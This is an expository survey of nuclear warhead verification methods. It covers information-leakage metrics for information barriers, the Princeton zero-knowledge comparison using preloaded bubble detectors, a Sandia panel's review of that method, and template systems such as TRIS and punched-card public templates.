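Reinhardt and colleagues tested the metric on a hypothetical treaty. A genuine item contains a fixed amount of cesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The inspector is allowed to learn whether the item is genuine but not which second isotope it contains. A sodium iodide detector counts gamma rays between 579 and 735 keV. The container can be in one of six states.

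| Contents | Genuine? | Average counts per second | Chance of a pass, barrier A at n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 5 | 0 |
| Cesium and cobalt | Yes | 1,510 | 0.91 |
| Cesium and yttrium | Yes | 1,450 | 0.92 |
| Cesium only | No | 1,020 | 0 |
| Cesium and extra cobalt | No | 1,750 | 0 |
| Cesium and extra yttrium | No | 1,700 | 0 |

Barrier A shows "valid" if the count falls within n standard deviations of 1,480, the midpoint between the two genuine items' average counts. One standard deviation is about 38 counts, so at n = 2 the range runs from 1,403 to 1,557. Barrier B has two ranges, one around each of those averages.

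The paper's table of pass probabilities appears to be one row off. It lists 0.91 for the yttrium item, 0.92 for the fake with only cesium, and zero for the cobalt item. But the fake's 1,020 counts are far outside the passing range and the cobalt item's 1,510 are well inside it, so 0.91 and 0.92 must belong to the genuine items, as shown above.

Reinhardt and colleagues report that barrier A leaks nearly 0.8 bits about the second isotope, out of a possible 1 bit, when n is about 3.75. They find that it leaks very little when n is below 1, but still gives a reasonable amount of information about whether the item is genuine. Barrier B is better at identifying genuine items, giving more than 0.6 bits at some settings, but it leaks a lot about the isotope at every setting. The researchers conclude that barrier A with n below 1 might be a reasonable design, though only for this example.

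The pass probabilities point to more leakage than that. Suppose an inspector is sure that the container holds either the genuine yttrium item or the cobalt fake, and thinks the two equally likely. With Barrier A at n = 2, a green light proves that the isotope is yttrium, and a red light makes cobalt 93 percent likely. On average the light gives this inspector 0.79 bits, or 0.80 with slightly different starting odds. The same calculation gives more than a third of a bit at n = 1.

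Barrier A also leaks less than barrier B at low settings partly because it is stricter at the same n. At n = 1, barrier A passes genuine items only about 55 percent of the time, so an honest host would fail nearly half its inspections. Barrier B passes them about 84 percent of the time, because its two ranges have already merged into one that is wider than barrier A's.

The inspector in this calculation assumes beforehand that a genuine item would contain yttrium, and so learns the isotope only by learning whether the item is genuine. An inspector who considered only the two genuine items, and thought them equally likely, would gain about 0.0002 bits at n = 2, because both pass almost equally often. The worst-case figure therefore counts as leakage whether the item is genuine, which is what the barrier is meant to reveal. Reinhardt and colleagues try to balance this with a second figure,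 the information about legitimacy under the same worst-case beliefs. For the inspector who expects yttrium or a fake, the two figures are identical, so a designer could not reduce one without reducing the other.

### A pass on plutonium mass

The same method works for a mass threshold. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that an inspector thinks a pit's plutonium mass could be anything from 0.5 to 8.5 kilograms, with every value equally likely, and that the detector is perfect. A pass at threshold T leaves the range from T to 8.5 kilograms, so it gives

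log₂ [8 / (8.5 − T)] bits.

| Threshold (kg) | Chance of a pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | none possible | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.30 | 2.42 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row matches the Los Alamos demonstration, whose threshold was an already published minimum. With a 2-kilogram threshold, like the one in AVNG, a pass removes less than a fifth of the range. A fail reveals much more, because it leaves only the masses between 0.5 and 2 kilograms. A yes-or-no result gives at most 1 bit on average, though a single unlikely result can give more.

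On the Sandia metric, however, the thresholds of 2 and 4.5 kilograms both score 1 bit. For either one, an inspector might think a pass and a fail equally likely, and would then learn 1 bit from the result. The metric therefore doesn't show that 2 kilograms is the safer choice for the host. To distinguish the two, the parties would have to agree on which prior beliefs are reasonable, and the worst-case approach was meant to avoid guessing at those beliefs. Only the 500-gram threshold scores zero, provided everyone accepts the published minimum.

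### What the host reveals by agreeing

These figures assume that the inspector learns nothing until the light comes on. In practice, a host will not agree to a threshold that its own items would fail. If an inspector proposes 4.5 kilograms and the host accepts, the inspector can infer that the items contain at least that much, and so gains the whole bit before the measurement. The green light then adds no information, so a leakage calculation that covered only the machine would give zero.

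Refusing a proposed threshold also reveals information. If the host rejects a threshold of 4.5 kilograms and then accepts one of 2 kilograms, the mass probably lies between the two, which amounts to 1.68 bits of information. If the host accepted every threshold its items could pass and refused all others, four well-chosen proposals would narrow the range from 8 kilograms to 500 grams.

The need for reliable passes tightens the bound further. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true mass, and the host is known to want a margin of 3 standard deviations, as the American design of 2001 required. An item must then have a mass of at least 2.86 kilograms to pass a 2-kilogram threshold with that margin, so the host reveals 0.50 bits rather than 0.30 by accepting the threshold.

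Langner and colleagues expected each store to have its own threshold, and the same formula gives the amount of information this would reveal. In the earlier example of two stores, a common threshold of 2.4 kilograms would reveal 0.39 bits about the pits in each store, while a separate threshold of 4 kilograms for the store with the heavier pits would reveal 0.83 bits about the pits there.

Database researchers have faced the same problem. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe a database of three secret numbers that refuses any question whose answer would expose one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. The database would refuse only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals them all. The remedy is to base each decision to answer or refuse only on the questions and earlier answers. The user could then have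 predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it.

A host could follow the same principle by choosing its threshold from public information alone. The Los Alamos team did so, and its public source also guaranteed that American pits would reach the threshold. Without such a guarantee, a host that found its items were too light would have to withdraw from the agreed threshold or let them fail, and either would reveal that their mass was below it.

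### Items close to the threshold

When an item lies only slightly above the threshold, repeated measurements reveal how far above it lies, because random error makes the share of passes depend on that distance. With a perfect detector, further measurements would add nothing. *Signal Recovery From 1-Bit Quantized Noisy Samples via Adaptive Thresholding* (2018) confirms that some noise can increase the information in a yes-or-no comparison.

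Suppose the threshold is 2,000 grams, the item contains 2,200 grams, and the error has a standard deviation of 220 grams, or 10 percent. This is realistic, since Kerr and colleagues obtained the same spread for plutonium-240 mass with the Fission Meter. The item lies 200/220, or 0.91, standard deviations above the threshold, so it passes about 82 percent of the time. An inspector who sees 82 passes in 100 can estimate the mass from that rate. In a normal distribution, an 82 percent pass rate corresponds to a mass about 0.915 standard deviations above the threshold, which is 2,000 + 0.915 × 220, or about 2,200 grams.

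The accuracy of such an estimate follows from a formula in Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*. If σ is the standard deviation of one measurement, N the number of measurements, p the chance of a pass, and φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at z standard deviations from its center, the standard error is approximately

(σ / √N) × √[p(1 − p)] / φ(z).

For 100 measurements of this item, the standard error of the mass estimate is 32 grams, or 1.5 percent, so the estimate would usually fall within 2 percent of the true mass. The full readings would have given a standard error of 1 percent. The information barrier would have hidden every reading, but the pass-or-fail results would still have revealed the mass almost as precisely as the readings themselves.

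The next table shows how a wider margin protects the host. The threshold stays at 2 kilograms and the error at 10 percent of the true mass.

| True mass (kg) | Expected passes in 100 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50 | 1.3% |
| 2.2 | 82 | 1.5% |
| 2.5 | 98 | 2.8% |
| 3.0 | almost 100 | usually no estimate possible |

A 3-kilogram item has a 96 percent chance of passing all 100 tests. If it does, the inspector gets only a lower bound on its mass, although one somewhat higher than the threshold. A 2.46-kilogram item would pass all 100 only about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the item is heavier than that.

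Kipnis and Duchi also show that an observer who can adjust the threshold once, after a first batch of results, can estimate the hidden value nearly as well as one who used the most revealing threshold from the start. That threshold equals the hidden value. An inspector who persuaded the host to raise the threshold between inspections could bring it closer to the hidden value and undo the protection of a wide initial margin.

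These estimates hold only if errors vary independently from one measurement to the next. Repetition does not remove a constant error, such as the Fission Meter system's 30 percent overestimate. An inspector unaware of that error would put a 1.7-kilogram item at about 2.2 kilograms. One result from each of 100 pits of the same type would reveal about as much as repeated measurements of one pit, as long as the pits were nearly identical.

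The remeasurement procedure that Whiteson and MacArthur wanted would therefore be safer if the machine combined the readings behind the barrier and showed one light for the whole series. The average of 100 readings of the 2,200-gram item would have a standard deviation of 22 grams, so the threshold would be 9 standard deviations away. The item would practically always pass, which would help an honest host, and the inspector would have no pass rate to analyze. However, the measurement would take much longer.

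### Measuring closeness to the truth

In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), published two years before the Sandia proposal, Macdonald and Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued against relying on mutual information. They pointed out that a host does not mind if an inspector becomes confident of something false. Entropy falls in that case too, because the inspector is less uncertain. Ordinary mutual information also assumes that the inspector started with the correct probabilities, in which case the host would have had little left to protect.

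Macdonald and Kemp instead measure how much closer the inspector's beliefs come to the truth. If an item's true property is θ and the inspector sees result x, the inspector has learned

log₂ [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] bits.

The calculated value is negative if the measurement misleads the inspector. Its average over a class of warheads and all possible results has two parts. "Natural learning" is the mutual information between the property and the result, calculated with the true probabilities. "Corrective learning" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual frequencies of the results and the frequencies the inspector expected.

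The host can calculate natural learning without guessing what the inspector believes. Because corrective learning is never negative, natural learning is a lower limit on the average leak. There is no general upper limit. When every pit of a type has the same mass, the lower limit is zero and doesn't help the host. For example, if all of them contain 5 kilograms, every pit passes a perfect test with a threshold of 4.5 kilograms, so the result doesn't vary and natural learning is zero. The inspector from the earlier example gave a pass only a 50% chance, so corrective learning is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, it is 0.30 bits. These figures match the earlier ones and depend entirely on the inspector's prior beliefs.

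Macdonald and Kemp tested their measure in a simulation of 10,000 warheads, each measured up to 100 times. Their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best estimate, compared with 0.45 for the change in entropy. In a second simulation, the host added a secret random amount to each measurement, and the inspector's estimates settled on wrong values. The entropy measure kept rising as if the inspector were learning, while Macdonald and Kemp's measure fell in almost every case.

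Their measure suits a host's private decision better than a negotiation, because calculating it requires the true distribution of the secret property, which the host can hardly share with the inspector. The Sandia metric does not require that distribution, so both sides can check it, but it may assume an inspector unlike any real one.

### Limits of a score in bits

Mutual information is an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* argues that an average is better suited to a channel used many times than to an adversary who sees one output. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proposes a stricter measure, maximal leakage, based on how much an output can improve an adversary's chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. For barrier A at n = 2, the maximal leakage about the container's contents is roughly 0.94 bits, while the Sandia metric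 gives 0.80 bits. The gap can be far larger in other systems. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) leaves open whether maximal leakage is too cautious or the other measures are too low.

None of these measures accounts for how useful a bit is. Narrowing the range of a pit's possible mass from 8 kilograms to 4 reveals 1 bit, and so does narrowing it from 200 grams to 100, but the second may be far more useful to someone modeling the weapon. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the host calculate the leakage for each property separately and weight the results by importance. They expect the host to keep the weights secret, because the weights would show which properties matter most.

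The calculations also assume that information can leave the machine only through the light. A hidden transmitter or a measurement file left on a computer could reveal the full mass even if the machine scored zero. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest extending their method to barriers that partly fail, which would require a probability for each kind of failure.

No parties to an agreement have settled how many bits would be too many to reveal, and the American legal test of "undue risk" doesn't set a limit in bits.

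## The Princeton zero-knowledge comparison of a warhead with a reference item

Even if a machine reveals only a red or green light, the parties still have to agree on a public list of attributes and thresholds. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) object that the attributes may themselves be sensitive because they have to describe real warheads. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston add that a host who knows the thresholds knows exactly which substitutions would go undetected.

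In that 2012 paper, the three researchers, from Princeton University, its Plasma Physics Laboratory and Microsoft, proposed a method that doesn't use attributes. Like earlier template systems, it checks only whether an item is the same as a reference item. Those systems needed an information barrier to hide their measurements, but in the Princeton method the inspector can see the final counts because a genuine item's counts contain no secrets.

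### Marbles in buckets

The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements. The Princeton researchers explain the idea with an example, quoted by Portside, in which Alice has two cups that each hold X marbles, where X is between 1 and 100. She wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him X.

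Alice privately puts 100 − X marbles in each of two buckets. Bob, who cannot see inside, decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If each cup holds 40 marbles, each bucket starts with 60 and ends with 100. Bob would have counted 100 whatever X was, so he learns nothing about X.

Suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 40 and 30. She can put 60 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, but she must do so before Bob chooses. Half the time he pairs them as she hoped and finds 100 in both. Otherwise he finds 110 and 90 and catches her. If they repeat the test with fresh buckets, she escapes detection in all n rounds with probability 1/2^n, or about 3 percent for five rounds.

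A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a statement but discloses the statement itself. For example, a zero-knowledge proof that a pit contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium would tell the inspector that it does. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, count even a trustworthy information barrier with a single pass-or-fail light as a zero-knowledge proof. The Princeton method avoids a public figure for the warhead because it proves that two items are the same, a statement that contains no figure.

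### From marbles to neutrons

In the physical version, a generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) through the item at an array of detectors. The item absorbs or scatters some of the neutrons, so the counts behind it form an image, like an X-ray, that would reveal the warhead's design. The host therefore preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count, as Alice does with her buckets.

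Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, propose using bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The tube stores its count without electronics, which either side might otherwise tamper with. The host loads a tube by exposing it to neutrons in advance. Their 2013 protocol works as follows:

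1. The two sides choose a reference item, ideally at random from deployed weapons, and bring it to the inspection site in a sealed container, along with the items the host has declared.
2. They agree on a total count, Nmax, which is the highest count a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the orientations and detector positions to measure.
4. The host privately works out the count N that a genuine warhead would give at each position, and loads two tubes for that position with about Nmax − N bubbles each.
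5. The inspector decides which tube of each pair to use with the reference item and which with the declared item.
6. They expose both items to the same number of neutrons and count the bubbles.

Suppose Nmax is 5,000, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 bubbles at one position and 4,500 at another. The host loads 3,000 bubbles for the first position and 500 for the second. Both totals are about 5,000, so the image is flat.

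The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so a count of 5,000 has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. If the host loaded exactly 3,000 bubbles at the first position, only the 2,000 new ones would vary, and the total would have a standard deviation of about 45. At the second position it would be 67. After enough repetitions, an inspector could work out the secret image from these differences. To prevent this, the preload must also vary randomly, with a variance equal to its average. The preload's variance of 3,000 and the measurement's variance of 2,000 then add up to 5,000, and the total is the same at every position.

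An inspector could have used a computer to generate the numbers that a perfect match produces, without ever seeing a warhead. A perfect match therefore reveals no information about the design, whatever the inspector believed beforehand.

### The odds of catching a fake

With one reference item and one fake, the host can prepare a matching set of tubes for each and hope that the inspector assigns each set to the item it was made for. If the inspector assigns whole sets, the host goes undetected for n rounds with probability 1/2^n, as in the marble game. The 2013 protocol is stricter because the inspector chooses separately for each pair of tubes. If the fake differs noticeably from the reference item at ten positions, all ten choices must match the host's preparation, and the chance of going undetected in even one round is 1 in 1,024.

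Testing many items together also reduces the need for repetition. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of 25 declared items and one reference item, for which the host prepares 26 sets. If one item is a fake with its own matching set, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the two, and so catches the host 96 percent of the time.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the best strategy for a cheating host with n items, including the reference item. The host does best with either a single fake or n − 1 fakes, and with a matching set for each. All the sets then end up in the right places with probability 1/n. If they don't, random variation may still hide the mismatch, with a probability of at most β. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most

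1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

For ten items and β = 0.1, this gives the host a 0.19 chance of success. The researchers think that may be low enough to deter a host, but the host in this example could be passing off nine fakes at once. A second round with a new random assignment would reduce the chance to less than 4 percent.

### Simulated substitutions

The 2012 paper tested an earlier version of the idea, in which the host loads pairs of hypothetical detectors with identical random numbers. In simulations, the comparison detected a pit from which the host had removed 800 grams of plutonium, as well as substitutes made of plutonium oxide and of lead. The oxide contained the same mass of plutonium as the genuine pit, so a test of plutonium mass alone would have passed it.

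The 2013 simulations used bubble detectors and the British Test Object, an unclassified ball about 19 centimeters across that laboratories use to calibrate weapon-imaging systems. Its layers include 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten with lead and set Nmax at 1,000. They chose a pass mark that would fail 5 percent of genuine items, which the inspector would then retest. With their best statistical test, data from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the lead version more than 99 percent of the time.

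In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), the same three researchers raised Nmax to 5,000 and tried a subtler change, removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of the total, from one part of the outer ring. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reports that the method should detect both missing tungsten and tungsten replaced with lead, even with fairly small neutron doses.

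Neutrons at 14 MeV split different isotopes of uranium or plutonium almost equally well, so a host might substitute material of the wrong isotopic composition without being detected. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) therefore simulates a second measurement with neutrons of about 300 keV. The detectors ignore slow neutrons and count only the faster ones from fissions inside the item, whose number depends on its isotopes. The simulated fake was a plutonium ball with 81.2 percent plutonium-239 instead of 93.7 percent. If the rest was plutonium-240, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was about 0.23, so the older attribute test with a limit of 0.1 would normally have caught the fake too. Other researchers have built comparison methods that are sensitive to isotopes from the start.

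### The experiment with steel and aluminum cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminum in place of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern that served as the reference item and covered them with an aluminum hood. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the hood. An inch of steel stops 44 percent of the 14 MeV neutrons, and an inch of aluminum stops 27 percent, so the number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on the pattern.

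The team loaded the detectors with the complement of the reference item's image, then measured an identical pattern and four altered ones. Because bubbles hide one another in photographs, they kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles and added up ten exposures, for an Nmax of 1,191. They squared each detector's deviation from Nmax, divided it by the variance expected for a genuine item, and added the seven results to get a score, T, which should average about 7 for a matching pattern.

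| Pattern under the hood | T | Chance that a matching pattern would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.60 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.88 | 1.3% |

The first three alterations were unmistakable, but the aluminum cube was borderline. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues describes an earlier run with an Nmax of only 154, in which single inspections did not always detect this change and the team had to average the results of five. Larger counts help because random variation shrinks relative to the total. One standard deviation is about 8 percent of 154, 3 percent of 1,191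 and 1.4 percent of 5,000.

The experiment's random variation also fell short of the ideal. Limited precision in calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference image raised the expected variance from Nmax to 2Nmax plus the reference item's own count. The average expected variance was 2,964. Subtracting 2Nmax (2 × 1,191) leaves 582, so the reference pattern let through about 49 percent of the neutrons on average. An inspector would need many measurements to estimate the variance this accurately, and the host could remove most of this information by measuring the reference image for longer.

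The experiment showed that preloading can hide an image and still expose a changed object. The team used one orientation and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) includes among its open questions whether such measurements are practical and safe on real warheads. Goldston, Gläser and colleagues propose a way to avoid counting bubbles, which is slow, in *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*. They would print the complement on a transparency, add the two images optically, and record the sum with a camera.

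### How different is too different?

The method removes the public threshold for plutonium mass, but the two sides still need a threshold for how far a count may stray from Nmax. No two warheads are identical, and Philippe and colleagues leave the parties to define a "significant" difference. In the test where an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, the result would have depended on that definition. The parties would have caught the swap if they failed any item whose score a match had less than a 5 percent chance of producing, but a 1 percent limit would have let the item pass.

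A simple rule would fail an item if any detector's count differed too much from Nmax. With 367 detectors, as in the 2013 simulations, and an Nmax of 5,000, a limit of 3 standard deviations allows a difference of 212 bubbles. But with so many detectors, about 63 percent of genuine items would fail by chance. To fail only 5 percent of genuine items, the parties would have to allow 3.8 standard deviations, or about 270 bubbles. A fake that differed from a real warhead by 1 percent of Nmax at every position would then pass about 70 percent of the time. A test that adds up the squared deviations, like the one in the cube experiment, would be better at detecting small differences spread over many detectors.

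A host can also exploit the tolerance by loading every tube with a bubble count halfway between what the real warhead and a fake would each need to reach 5,000. Suppose the real warhead adds 2,000 bubbles at some position and the fake adds 2,100. If the host loads 2,950 bubbles into both tubes, the totals average 4,950 for the real warhead and 5,050 for the fake, both within one standard deviation of 5,000. Letting the inspector choose tubes at random gives no protection because both hold the same load. Only larger counts or repeated measurements would expose the difference.

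The tolerance is safer to publish than a minimum plutonium mass because it describes a difference between two items. But a host that insisted on a wide tolerance might reveal that it builds its warheads with a good deal of variation, or that it wants room to cheat.

Nmax is another public number. For 14 MeV neutrons, the parties can measure it with an empty beam, so it reveals nothing about the warhead. With the slower neutrons, an empty beam produces almost no bubbles, and the host has to choose an Nmax above the warhead's secret count because it cannot load a negative number of bubbles. In Glaser and Goldston's simulation, the plutonium ball gave about 1,540 bubbles and Nmax was 10,000. An Nmax of 1,600 would nearly have disclosed the secret count. But the large margin raised the standard deviation of the total from about 40 bubbles to 100, or 6.5 percent of the ball's count, which would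 make small changes harder to detect.

### What a mismatch reveals

The host's secrets are safe only if the items match and the measurement goes as planned. If someone put an empty container in the beam by mistake, a tube preloaded with 3,000 bubbles would gain another 5,000. The inspector could subtract 5,000 from the total to find the preload, and conclude that the warhead's count at that position is 2,000. Doing this for every detector would reveal the complete image.

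In an interview reported in Davinroy's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser argues that the risk of exposing secrets would deter a host from cheating. An honest host that makes a mistake runs the same risk, whereas the red light on an attribute machine reveals only that the item failed.

Harmless manufacturing differences could also show up in the measurements. If a warhead lets through 1 percent more neutrons than the reference item, a count of 2,000 becomes 2,020. Random variation would hide the extra 20 bubbles in a single measurement, but they would be detectable in the average of 100 measurements, which has a standard deviation of 7. More measurements therefore make it easier both to catch a careful cheat and to learn how genuine warheads differ.

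Glaser and colleagues suggest that the host could shuffle the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector might then learn that small differences exist, but not where in the warhead they are. But shuffling also hides clusters of unusual counts, which can help the inspector spot a missing piece.

### The Sandia panel's review

On September 3, 2014, researchers from Sandia National Laboratories and MacArthur of Los Alamos met to examine the proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, praises the inspector's last-minute choice of tubes, which could make other kinds of measurement more trustworthy too. But it describes the method as closer to ordinary template matching than to a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography.

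A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because Bob could have invented the record of his exchange with Alice. In arms control, by contrast, both sides may want to convince other countries. A host might also have reasons to fail a test on purpose, for example to keep others uncertain about its arsenal.

The panel also doubted that inspectors could rely on repetition. A computer can repeat a cryptographic exchange in seconds, but each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, so more than a few dozen measurements per item seemed unrealistic. Testing a large batch together, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest, addresses much of this concern. It helps less with pairs or small groups of items, and random variation can still force a retest.

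Information could also leak by accident. If the beam delivered 2 percent too few neutrons, a count that should be 2,000 bubbles would fall 40 short, and one that should be 4,500 would fall 90 short. These shortfalls are proportional to the warhead's secret counts, so over many inspections they would form a faint copy of the image. A slightly misplaced item would similarly reveal the edges of its parts. Marleau and colleagues suggest monitoring the beam with a separate detector and, like the Princeton team, shuffling the tubes before counting. They leave open whether the spread of the shuffled counts could still reveal something.

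Glaser and Goldston propose that the host inspect the results before releasing them. Someone would first photograph the tubes without developing the film. The host would then check the tubes in private and, if they showed nothing sensitive, give them to the inspector. The inspector would compare the tubes with the developed photographs to make sure nobody had altered the tubes.

This protects an honest host from its own mistakes, but the panel warns that letting the host withhold results weakens the inspector's random choice. A cheating host could withhold every round in which the inspector had paired the tubes unfavorably, so its chance of escaping detection would no longer halve with each round. The parties would need to limit the number of withheld results or treat each one as a failure.

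The panel expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment can reject a fake, but a rejection might expose the preload. It suggested that the inspector bring an object that should fail, but left open how to share that result safely. An inspector could at least watch the equipment reject unclassified objects such as the steel and aluminum cubes. Under the 2016 protocol, the inspector can also have some tubes cleared of bubbles and exposed again after each inspection to check that they work.

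### Is the reference item genuine?

Like any template method, the Princeton method needs a genuine reference item. Marleau and colleagues point out that without one, every item the host has declared might match an empty container. The panel saw no alternative to using an item that the inspector already had reason to trust.

Like Kowitt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers would rely on deployed weapons. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes measuring a large group of items, including some the inspector has picked from deployed missiles. The reasoning is that at least some deployed warheads must be real, so if all the items match, all are real.

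The argument is stronger if the inspector picks several warheads. Suppose a host has 100 single-warhead missiles, ten of which carry fakes, and the inspector picks three at random. A mixture of real and fake warheads would produce a mismatch, and the chance that all three are fakes is about 1 in 1,350. To raise that chance to even, the host would need fakes on about 80 of the missiles, and so would have to give up most of that force's deterrent value. The panel recommends research on choosing several warheads in this way.

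Random selection works less well for warheads that are no longer deployed. If the host has retired a whole type and keeps it only in storage, there may be no missile from which to take a trustworthy reference item. A warhead of another type would not match, even if both were genuine.

The inspector must also be sure that nobody swaps the reference item on its way from the missile to the inspection site. In the Princeton method, the item itself must be available at every later inspection, so the two sides might have to guard it for years. Marleau and colleagues ask whether a future protocol could compare today's items with a reference item measured long before, but they do not offer one. Vavrek and colleagues say that how to choose a genuine reference item is an open question for every template method, because a complete answer would require secret knowledge of how a country stores and moves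 its warheads.

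## Comparison systems with public templates or physical masks

The Princeton method compares two items without revealing what either contains, but the reference item must be present at every inspection. Template systems avoid this by measuring the reference item once and storing the result. The host must then ensure that neither the stored measurement nor later ones reveal the design. One way is to record the radiation so coarsely that little detail remains. Another is to place a mask in the beam, a piece of material whose composition only the host knows. The inspector then sees the combined effect of the item and the mask and cannot easily separate the two.

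### Recognizing a pit from 16 numbers

Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons, have used coarse gamma measurements to confirm which pits their sealed containers hold. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe a version that Sandia built for arms control, known as TRIS. Its sodium iodide detector cannot separate the close plutonium peaks near 640 keV that attribute machines use. TRIS coarsens the spectrum further by adding up the counts in 16 broad energy groups, and those 16 totals, minus background, are the template. (The 2001 paper counts 17 channels, perhaps because one group combines two separate ranges.)

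Genuine items of the same type differ slightly, so TRIS makes an allowance for each group. The table gives some of the allowances Seager presented in 2007.

| Energy range (keV) | Main source of the rays | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 172–198 | Uranium-235 | 1% |
| 350–390 | Plutonium-239 | 1% |
| 600–711 | Americium-241, which varies in plutonium | 20% |
| 936–1,090 | Uranium-238 | 1% |
| 2,480–2,750 | Uranium-232, which varies in enriched uranium | 30% |

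TRIS ignores two groups, one because small calibration errors distort it and the other because it contains uranium-237, whose amount in plutonium varies. For each remaining group, the software divides the difference between the item and the template by the expected uncertainty and squares the result. It reports a match if the average of these squares is below 4.

In trials at Pantex, an earlier Sandia system and two others clearly distinguished different types of weapons and components. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, adds that identifying an individual item was very difficult. A template can therefore support a claim about an item's type, but inspectors would need seals or tags to ensure that a host did not present the same warhead twice.

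Sixteen numbers can still reveal too much about a warhead, so TRIS keeps them behind an information barrier. It also signs the template digitally, using a key that it calculates from random numbers supplied by both sides. It loses the key when the power goes off. The host cannot later substitute another template without invalidating the signature. Sandia is still developing the system. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version whose circuit boards are easier to X-ray.

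### A template on a punched card

An inspector may find it hard to trust an electronic template that the host stores. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes punching the template into a card that a simple electromechanical device can read. Every measurement sorts counts into 12 energy groups, each 250 keV wide, and stops at exactly 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes. The host measures a warhead in private, punches the 12 unaltered counts into the card as binary numbers, and adds 208 binary digits of its own choosing.

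At the first inspection, the machine reads the card and displays a hash, a string of characters calculated from everything on the card. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the numbers or make a different card with the same hash. The host's extra digits prevent the inspector from finding the spectrum by hashing likely ones until one fits. The machine then measures a trusted reference item. If the measurement matches the card, both sides accept the card, and at later inspections they only have to check that the hash is the same, without measuring the reference item again.

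The template can stay entirely secret, or the two sides can make part of it public by laying a sheet with holes over the card. Uncovering the leading zeros of a count puts an upper limit on it. In one example, the uncovered zeros show that groups 5 to 8 contain fewer than 8,192 counts each and groups 9 to 12 fewer than 4,096 each. Because the total is fixed, the inspector can work out that the four lowest groups contain at least 213,000 counts, or 81 percent of the total. An inspector who knew that the host had uncovered every leading zero could also infer that a count with a limit of 8,192 was at least 4,096.

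Another sheet uncovers the last digit of each count, which shows only whether the count is odd or even. That digit can carry a full bit of information but is practically useless to a weapon designer. A third sheet reveals all of group 11 so that the inspector can check that the calibration is plausible. Most of the counts in that group come from a calibration source whose strength both sides know.

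The parties could uncover more digits over time without changing the card or its hash, but they could not take back a disclosure. If a government were willing to publish all 12 numbers, the machine would need no information barrier. Glaser and colleagues do not assess how likely governments are to reveal any of the numbers.

### The match score is another threshold

The card system compares each new count N with the template's count T and adds up the differences:

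χ² = Σ (N − T)² / T.

A perfect match scores 11 on average, and the researchers used a limit of 30. A genuine item would exceed this limit by chance once or twice in 1,000 measurements. The researchers measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it scored well below 30 every time. The experiment included no fakes, so it tested only for false rejections.

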